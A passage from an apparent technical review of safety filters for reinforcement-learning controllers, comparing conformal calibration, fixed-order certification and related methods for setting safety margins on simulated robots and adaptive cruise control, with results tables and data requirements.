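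Kushwaha and Biron applied the test to 80 trained policies. For each policy, they tried 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times its margin at the end of training, with 300 episodes per margin. They certified 68 policies. The worst of these was unsafe in 4.0 percent of 200 further episodes, below the 5 percent limit.

All 12 policies that failed were for quadrotors and were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an alternative to SAC. Many of them had a true risk of about 3 or 7 percent. A policy with a 3 percent risk meets the requirement, but it passes a single 300-episode test less than half the time.

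The SAC policies for the quadrotor and the pole-balancing cart all passed with no margin. The margin mattered much more for the running robots. On Walker, the adapted margin had reduced speeding to 2.4 percent of steps, but 80 percent of episodes still contained at least one violation. The certified margins reduced the share of episodes with a violation to 0.1 percent, but they also cut the average return from 2,546 to 318 because the robot moved slowly. On HalfCheetah, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 28 to 0.1 percent, and the return fell from 2,710 to 1,878.

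The test also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added a filter.

### What the certificate leaves out

The order in which the margins are tested can cause good policies to fail. On the cart, the largest margin made the filter's limits impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed the first test and the procedure never reached the smaller margins. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second order and ran new episodes, and all 20 cart policies passed. Because they chose this order after a failure, the error probability for the two stages together is up to 10 percent instead of 5.

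Each certificate covers one frozen controller in one environment. Any further training of the policy invalidates the certificate, and Kushwaha and Biron require the engineer to switch off online adaptation of the margin. The theorem, though, requires only independent episodes from the same closed loop. An adaptive margin would meet that condition if it reset at the start of every episode, but not if it carried its adjustments into the next one.

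The environment can include disturbances. 19 of 20 quadrotor policies passed when each episode used one of six conditions, chosen at random. But the certificate limits only the average risk across conditions. A policy that is unsafe in 16 percent of episodes under one condition and safe under the other five has an overall risk of 2.7 percent, well below the limit.

### A cruise control filter calibrated on single steps

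The circular dependence also matters less if the filter has little influence on the errors. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They added a filter to 12 simulated controllers without retraining them.

The filter requires a gap of at least 3 meters plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, and a speed of at most 30 meters per second. At each step, it predicts the state 0.1 seconds ahead with eight models that combine different masses, road slopes and actuator strengths. It then picks the action closest to the controller's choice that meets both limits with a margin under all eight models. If no action qualifies, the car brakes as hard as it can.

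Zhou and colleagues computed the margin from 500 single steps of simulated driving. For each step, they measured the difference between the state another fixed model predicted and the state that followed. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 451st smallest difference, 0.092, which corresponds to about 9 centimeters of following distance.

A drive counts as unsafe if the car follows too closely at any step. In a development study, adding this margin raised the number of safe drives from 249 to 277 of 360. In a larger study, the margin raised the number from 1,993 to 2,102 of 2,400 and made only one previously safe drive unsafe. No car crashed in the larger study with or without the margin, so the benefit there was less tailgating.

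The guarantee covers one step at a time, and Zhou and colleagues did not estimate how much the change from calibration to driving could reduce coverage. Even for one step, the default margin is too small for coverage to guarantee safety. Each extra meter per second of speed adds 1.5 meters to the required gap, so an error in the predicted state can lower the safety value by up to 1.8 times the size of the error. The theorem therefore requires a margin of 0.166.

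On independent test steps, the margin covered 97 percent of the errors. But every 500-step drive had at least one error larger than the margin. The model assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, while in every drive that car brakes at 4 meters per second squared. Its speed then drops by 0.4 meters per second in a single step, more than four times the margin.

Zhou and colleagues also calibrated on the largest error in each drive and got values of 0.40 to 0.41. These values covered 165 of 180 drives with the old filter and 164 after they put the new values into the filter. Changing the filter therefore had almost no effect on coverage, probably because most of the largest errors came from the car ahead, which does not react to the filter.

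The studies that measured the margin's benefit compared it only with no margin, not with other ways of choosing one. The main comparison included several alternatives:

| Filter | Safe drives out of 2,400 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 904 |
| Fixed conformal margin | 2,133 | 0 |
| Margin set by ACI | 2,137 | 0 |
| Margin and models updated from recent errors | 2,262 | 0 |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 2,287 | 0 |
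| Barrier condition without a margin | 2,375 | 0 |

The most successful filter allowed the predicted safety value to fall by at most 20 percent per step under all eight models, so the car began to slow down earlier. This filter used no conformal prediction. In a later test, Zhou and colleagues tried several fixed margins on separate drives and kept the best one. With that margin, 162 of 180 drives were safe, compared with 157 for ACI and 158 for their own adaptive method. These small differences give no reason to think conformal calibration produces a better margin than trial and error.

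### Starting from a safe rule or a safe policy

Other methods start with something that is already safe and relax it gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank's lending rule can change how people spend, which in turn changes the data that the bank uses to predict defaults. Their method begins with a threshold known to cause no losses and collects new data in each round. It may relax the threshold from $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ to $\lambda$ if

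$$\text{measured loss at } \lambda \;+\; c \;+\; \tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \ \le\ \alpha$$

Here $c$ allows for sampling error, and the last term allows for the change in behavior. For a safety filter, $\lambda$ could be the margin and the loss could be the share of errors that exceed it. Suppose the risk limit is 10 percent, the current margin is 5 meters, $c$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 5 percentage points per meter. If 3 percent of the recorded errors exceed 4 meters, the sum for a 4-meter margin is 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 percent. The engineer may then reduce the margin to 4 meters, but has to collect new data before reducing it again.

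With high probability, every threshold along the way meets the risk limit. The engineer has to choose a $\tau$ larger than the true effect of the threshold on the losses. That effect is usually unknown, so this method shares the main difficulty of the iterative updates. It also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the loss in a given case. The one-dimensional example violates this assumption if the loss measures actual failures, because the largest margin in that example is the most dangerous. Li and colleagues tested the method on predictions of credit default, not on robots or vehicles.

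*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids an unknown $\tau$ by using the probabilities with which each policy chooses its actions. Suppose a safe policy chooses action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent of the time, and that A leads to harm in 1 percent of cases and B in 10 percent. Its risk is 1.9 percent. A new policy that chooses B 80 percent of the time has a risk of 8.2 percent. An engineer can estimate the new policy's risk by reweighting the safe policy's records, as under covariate shift. Each case of B gets a weight of 8 and each case of A about 0.22.

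Prinster and colleagues limit the size of these weights, which keeps the new policy close to the safe one. They search from strict limits to looser ones and use conformal calibration to decide where to stop. The guarantee holds for a finite number of samples, even if the risk does not rise steadily as the limit loosens. It requires a stationary environment and a safe policy with known action probabilities.

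They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. It would be harder to use on a long drive, where each action affects the states that follow and the weights of successive steps multiply. If the new policy were only 1 percent more likely than the old one to choose each of 600 recorded actions, the whole drive would have a weight of about 390. A few such drives could dominate the estimate. A filter that always makes the same choice in a given state provides no data on the alternatives.

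### Runs and crashes

All the robot and vehicle experiments in this section took place in simulators. On real hardware, the methods would differ in how much data they need and how many failures occur while the engineer collects it.

| Method | Data | Failures during collection |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative updates | 200 or 300 runs per round, for 10 to 20 rounds | Not needed, but the first filter may be unsafe |
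| Fixed-order certification | 300 episodes per margin, or 1,800 for six margins | Up to 8 for each margin that passes |
| Cruise control margin | 500 single steps | Not needed |
| Performative risk control | A new dataset in each round | Within the risk limit, with high probability |
| Conformal policy control | Records of the safe policy | Only those of the safe policy |

The iterative method measures model errors rather than failures, but its first calibration in the maze used 200 runs of a filter without a margin. If those runs were as dangerous as the later test runs without a margin, about 148 of them ended in a collision. Starting with a fairly safe filter would avoid most of these collisions.

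Certification needs real outcomes, so it can't avoid failures entirely. With 300 episodes per margin, an engineer can stop a test at the ninth unsafe episode, because the margin can no longer pass. Testing six margins then produces at most 49 unsafe episodes. That may be acceptable if an unsafe episode means a robot briefly exceeds a speed limit, but not if it means a car hits an obstacle.

Certification also allows candidate margins from any source. An engineer could freeze a safety critic, use the disagreement among several copies of it as the base margin in each state, and test different multiples of that margin in a fixed order. The engineer would then set how large the margin has to be from the count of unsafe episodes, using the disagreement only to decide where the filter is more cautious.
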